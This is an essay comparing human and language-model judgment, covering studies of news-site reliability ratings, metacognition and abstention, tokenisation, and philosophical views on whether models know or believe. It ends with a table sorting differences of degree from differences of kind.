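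The models did nearly as well when given only web addresses. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 without it, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. Loru and colleagues infer from this that the models may rely on associations learnt in training instead of evaluating a site's content. But most people could also say whether a famous newspaper is reliable without opening it. They would be relying on its reputation, which is testimony, and like the models, they would be wrong if new owners had started inventing stories last week.

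In a closer comparison, 50 people and a set of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash assessed Italian news sites by the same procedure. They chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 sites that both groups could assess, the people's verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. The agents identified all the unreliable sites but were far too strict, rejecting 77% of the sites that people had accepted. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents gave weight to whether a site discloses its owner, as professional fact-checkers do, while the people cared more about tone and style.

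Loru and colleagues think people probably chose accuracy by deliberating and models by association. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it recorded criteria, ratings and explanations, none of which reliably shows how a judgment was made. People have, for example, explained why they picked a photograph they had actually rejected. If NewsGuard's ratings are roughly right, the agents tracked unreliability better than the people did, so the study is poor evidence that people verify and models don't.

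Popular accounts made the result sound stronger than it was. Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* reports that both models and people judged hundreds of sites, but the 50 participants judged 37. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi concludes that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place", a claim the experiments with news sites did not test.

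### The seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi and colleagues find a fault line between humans and language models at each of their seven stages of judgment: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value. They think search, tools and memory don't remove these fault lines, so their argument holds only if at least one remains in a model that has all three.

The first difference is grounding. People start from sights, sounds and social cues, while a text-only model starts from words. Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest that a model given only a transcript may miss the threat in "say that again and see what happens". A person reading the transcript can't hear the tone of voice either, but a text-only model has never heard one. They draw the same conclusion about models with cameras, because these receive numerical encodings instead of exploring with a body. Yet the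 retina also turns light into signals before the rest of the brain receives anything. Tracking depends on whether the signals would have been different if the barrier had been up, and they would have been for both the eye and the camera.

Quattrociocchi's article describes a hypothetical doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. Most patients would prefer a doctor who has. But doctors who had examined thousands of patients were wrong about ulcers for decades, so contact with patients helps only with facts that affect what the doctor can see or feel.

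The parsing fault rests on an uneven comparison between the result of human perception and the first step of a model's processing. A person sees people and objects, while a tokeniser divides text without regard to meaning and may split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist". The human counterpart of tokenisation is the retina's point-by-point response, which doesn't contain people or objects either. In both cases later processing has to supply the structure. Tokenisation does explain some errors that people would not make, so by the second criterion there is a difference in kind in how such errors arise, but it doesn't follow that nothing in the model represents the situation.

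On experience, the paper contrasts human memories of particular events, and an early grasp of objects and other minds, with a model's statistical associations. Models don't have a childhood to learn from, but their associations can still form structure, such as the internal vectors that separated impossible events from unlikely ones. The taxi networks' impossible flyovers show how incomplete that structure can be, though people's understanding of how flush toilets work is also incomplete.

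The causal fault would be a difference of kind if models could not reason about causes at all. But the evidence Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite is that models perform substantially worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships. That is a difference of degree, since a system with no causal ability would have performed poorly on familiar relationships too. AI forecasters' trouble with conditional questions is similar evidence. A model that can run programs can also do small experiments by changing one line and observing the result.

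Motivation and value are harder to assess. People want things, fear death and suffer when they are wrong, and nobody has shown that any of this is true of a model. The paper says that training on human ratings adjusts a model's statistical tendencies without giving it preferences. That may be right, but describing the adjustment doesn't establish it. A child's upbringing could also be described as adjusting connections between nerve cells, and it does give the child preferences. The more important point for tracking is that motives can help or hinder it. A walker who cares about getting home will check the barrier, while one who badly wants the bridge to be open may misread the sign.

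### Can a model hold back?

The metacognitive fault is the easiest to test. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, such as noticing that one doesn't know an answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say models lack it entirely, because a model must always produce an output, while a person can refrain from judging. A model must output tokens, but those tokens can be "I don't know". They reply that such words are only linguistic constructions, with no internal signal of confidence behind them.

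In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal representation of confidence by adjusting its activations, and this changed how often it abstained. If abstaining were just a form of words, changing the confidence signal should not have had this effect. In a separate phase, they told the model how confident it should be before answering, which gave it a rule for using the signal.

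The signal may not measure quite what users want. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested models in two stages, with an option to abstain, and found that their stated confidence follows their commitment to an answer more closely than it follows their chance of being right. Jurors who find a confident witness more credible face the same problem with people. Together with the recent low rates of wrong guessing, these results suggest that models' self-monitoring is flawed but not absent.

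Critics of the fault lines argue that the whole divide is a difference in how well calibrated each side is. Any finite reasoner has to work with uncertain evidence, so it acts when its confidence is high enough and checks or waits when it isn't. The critics say people adjust their confidence through bodily consequences and AI systems through statistical patterns, but both use it in a similar way to decide when to act. They cite formal protocols under which AI systems do suspend judgment and monitor uncertainty.

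This is a good answer to the claim that such behaviour is impossible. It is weaker evidence about what a model does without a protocol, because the people who wrote the protocol may have supplied the threshold. It also can't explain every difference between the walker and a model without a feed, since a model could be as well calibrated as Ada and, like her, still need news from the bridge.

### Two other arguments for kind

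Broersen's claim in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* (2025) fits the definition of a difference in kind. Broersen allows that a chatbot's correct answers may entitle us to say it has knowledge, but argues that the chatbot doesn't use this knowledge as a basis for its own conversational behaviour. For example, a chatbot might explain that year-old news is a poor guide to the current state of a footbridge, then use year-old news to answer a question about the bridge. Broersen argues that more data and training would not help, because the core training technique cannot connect the knowledge to the behaviour.

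People are inconsistent in similar ways, as when doctors smoke, so examples of inconsistency are not enough to show a difference in kind. Broersen's argument requires the disconnect to be complete. Smolin and Wilder's results make this doubtful, since the probabilities that capable models stated largely predicted their decisions. Post-training also rewards what a model does in conversation, so an argument about next-token prediction alone would not settle the matter.

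In *The Human and the Mechanical*, Giannakidou and Mari (2024) see a difference in kind because people judge what is true and false, while a machine's purpose is to produce statistically plausible output. They hold that AI lacks *logos*, the Greek term for language and reason, "by definition". If their conclusion rests on that definition, no experiment could count for or against it. The definition also leaves open whether a system without *logos* could say that the bridge was closed only when it really was.

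### Knower, tool or speaker

Other researchers doubt that "human or machine judgment" is the right comparison. In 2024 Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim proposed that language models have instrumental knowledge, which consists of certain abilities. They took a model's success at tasks as evidence that it has inferred the structure of those tasks, and that structure may reflect real objects and processes. Whether a model also has the worldly knowledge that people have is a separate question, and the answer can be a matter of degree.

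Goddu, Noë and Thompson object in *LLMs don't know anything* that this treats language models as agents when they are models. We use a model such as a map to find our way, but nobody thinks the map knows the way. But a map doesn't answer questions about towns it has never shown, run a test, or revise a program when the test fails. The more of these things a system does, the less its behaviour supports the objection, and the more the objection has to rest on a theory of what agents are.

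Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know*, takes a middle position based on tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990 as a structure inside a system that explains a whole pattern of its behaviour. For instance, someone who answers a hundred different questions about Paris correctly may have tacit knowledge if one internal state explains all her answers, but not if each comes from a separate habit. Davies denied that neural networks could have such knowledge, but Budding argues that some features of language models meet the conditions. Researchers can therefore test the second criterion by looking for a common cause behind a person's answers and behind a model's.

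In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large models are a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Such technologies let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of traders have learnt. On this view, asking whether a model is as intelligent as a person is like asking whether a library is as intelligent as a person.

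Gopnik had earlier distinguished passing on what others know from finding out what is true. In 2023 she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy described tests in which participants had to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. A ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but the teapot has the right shape. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and the language models of the time did less well. Those models are several generations old, and Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem is hard to describe as passing on what others knew. The view still fits a text-only model's knowledge of the footbridge very well, because all of it came from reporters and other writers. But a technology can still track facts, as a barometer does.

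In *Talking about Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan warns against unthinkingly applying our intuitions about other people to AI systems. For Shanahan, a model that completes "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi" doesn't thereby believe anything about Burundi. Belief in the full sense requires being able to tell truth from falsehood and to revise one's view in the light of what happens. A bare language model only outputs likely words, but Shanahan treats larger systems built around one separately, and talk of belief becomes less misleading as they gain ways to consult the world. This standard is close to live correction, and it separates systems that can consult the world from those that can't, which puts some language models on the same side as people.

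### Is human language any different?

In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz argues that human language works the same way as a language model's, producing further language, images and coordinated action without ever being grounded in external reality. He imagines archaeologists who find clay tablets in an unknown script. Someone discovers that the left half of each tablet is enough to predict the right half, though nobody yet knows what the symbols mean. Barenholtz argues that language models show our own language has this property, since they learn to talk from the relations between words alone. A model learns "red" only as something that tends to occur near "blood" and "firetruck".

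If so, people and models would be the same kind of speaker, but only because people had less than they thought. But the argument moves too quickly from what is enough to continue a text to what shaped it. "Red" occurs near "firetruck" because many fire engines are red, which is another case of inherited tracking. The success of language models is therefore compatible with the world having shaped language at every point. One reader, Phillip Hart, replied to Barenholtz that children first learn many words by hearing adults use them for particular people and things, and only later pick up the patterns between words.

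Bolhuis, Moro, Crain and Fong (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, take almost the opposite view. They hold that human language depends on a mental system that builds thoughts hierarchically, with phrases inside larger phrases. This system develops with little outside input and can distinguish real languages from impossible ones. Language models, by contrast, need vast amounts of data and work on strings of words. If they are right, people and models need different explanations for their grammar. That difference in kind in how sentences arise would matter to a linguist, but the walker could still use her sentence to report the barrier, and the model with the council's feed could still use its own to report the clerk's entry.

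The verdict often depends on a theory of mind that somebody accepted before looking at any model, as Millière and Buckner emphasise. An interpretationist will find mostly differences of degree. Someone who thinks that minds need living bodies will find a difference in kind that adding a camera cannot remove. Searle would ask whether the machine has the causal powers of a brain. All three could still agree about what a given system would have answered if the bridge had been open.

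### One life or many

Senses, action and real-time correction depend on equipment, but people also differ from models because they have something at stake, live a single continuous life and keep learning.

Henry Molaison's case suggests that the difference in learning is one of degree. After an operation for epilepsy in 1953, he could hardly form new memories of facts or events, though he still learnt some skills, such as tracing a shape while looking at it in a mirror. He could see what was in front of him and hold a conversation but soon forgot both, somewhat like a model that can use a camera and follow a conversation but whose weights don't change. He could have noticed that the footbridge was closed, turned back, and walked to it again an hour later. His beliefs still tracked what he could see. Learning after training therefore affects how long a correction lasts more than whether one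 can happen, and frequent retraining would gradually narrow the gap.

Because a person lives a single life, their beliefs come up against one another, but what a model says in one conversation need never be compared with what it says in another. If software saved a verified correction from one conversation and supplied it to all the others, though, thousands of users could benefit within seconds, and no person can share a memory that way. Existing theories of belief were written with people in mind, and they don't settle whether many linked conversations would amount to one believer.

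Stakes are uncertain for a different reason. There is no agreed test of whether anything matters to a model. Consequences help to make weather forecasters accurate, but training also penalises a model's errors, whether or not those errors matter to it.

In the table, "degree" and "kind" refer to the comparison with a person, and only as far as tracking current facts is concerned.

| Difference | Text-only model | Model with tools and sensors | Person | Reason for the verdict |
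|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | None: **kind** | Cameras or instruments, where connected: **degree** | Sight, touch, hearing and others | More text never becomes a view of the bridge, but cameras can improve in small steps |
| Action | Can only output text: **kind** | Runs code, uses tools, sometimes moves a robot: **degree** | Can push, move and try again | More text can't carry out a new test, while tools allow some tests and robots allow more |
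| Live correction | Only what a user types in: **kind** for facts that nobody has supplied | Works where a good channel and an independent check exist: **degree** | Good for nearby things, often dependent on others elsewhere | Without a channel, better reasoning can't reveal a fresh change |
| Stakes | None known: **undecided** | None known, though errors can damage equipment: **undecided** | Injury, loss, embarrassment | Nobody can yet test whether anything matters to a model, and accuracy may not require it |
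| A single continuing life | Many separate conversations: **undecided** | Saved notes can link some of them: **undecided** | One body, memory and set of plans | Memory can grow in small steps, but it is unclear whether linked copies make one believer |
| Learning after training | Nothing lasts beyond the conversation: **degree** | Notes last, and developers can retrain: **degree** | Continues throughout life, unless injury prevents it | Retraining can become more frequent, and Molaison tracked what he saw without lasting new memories |
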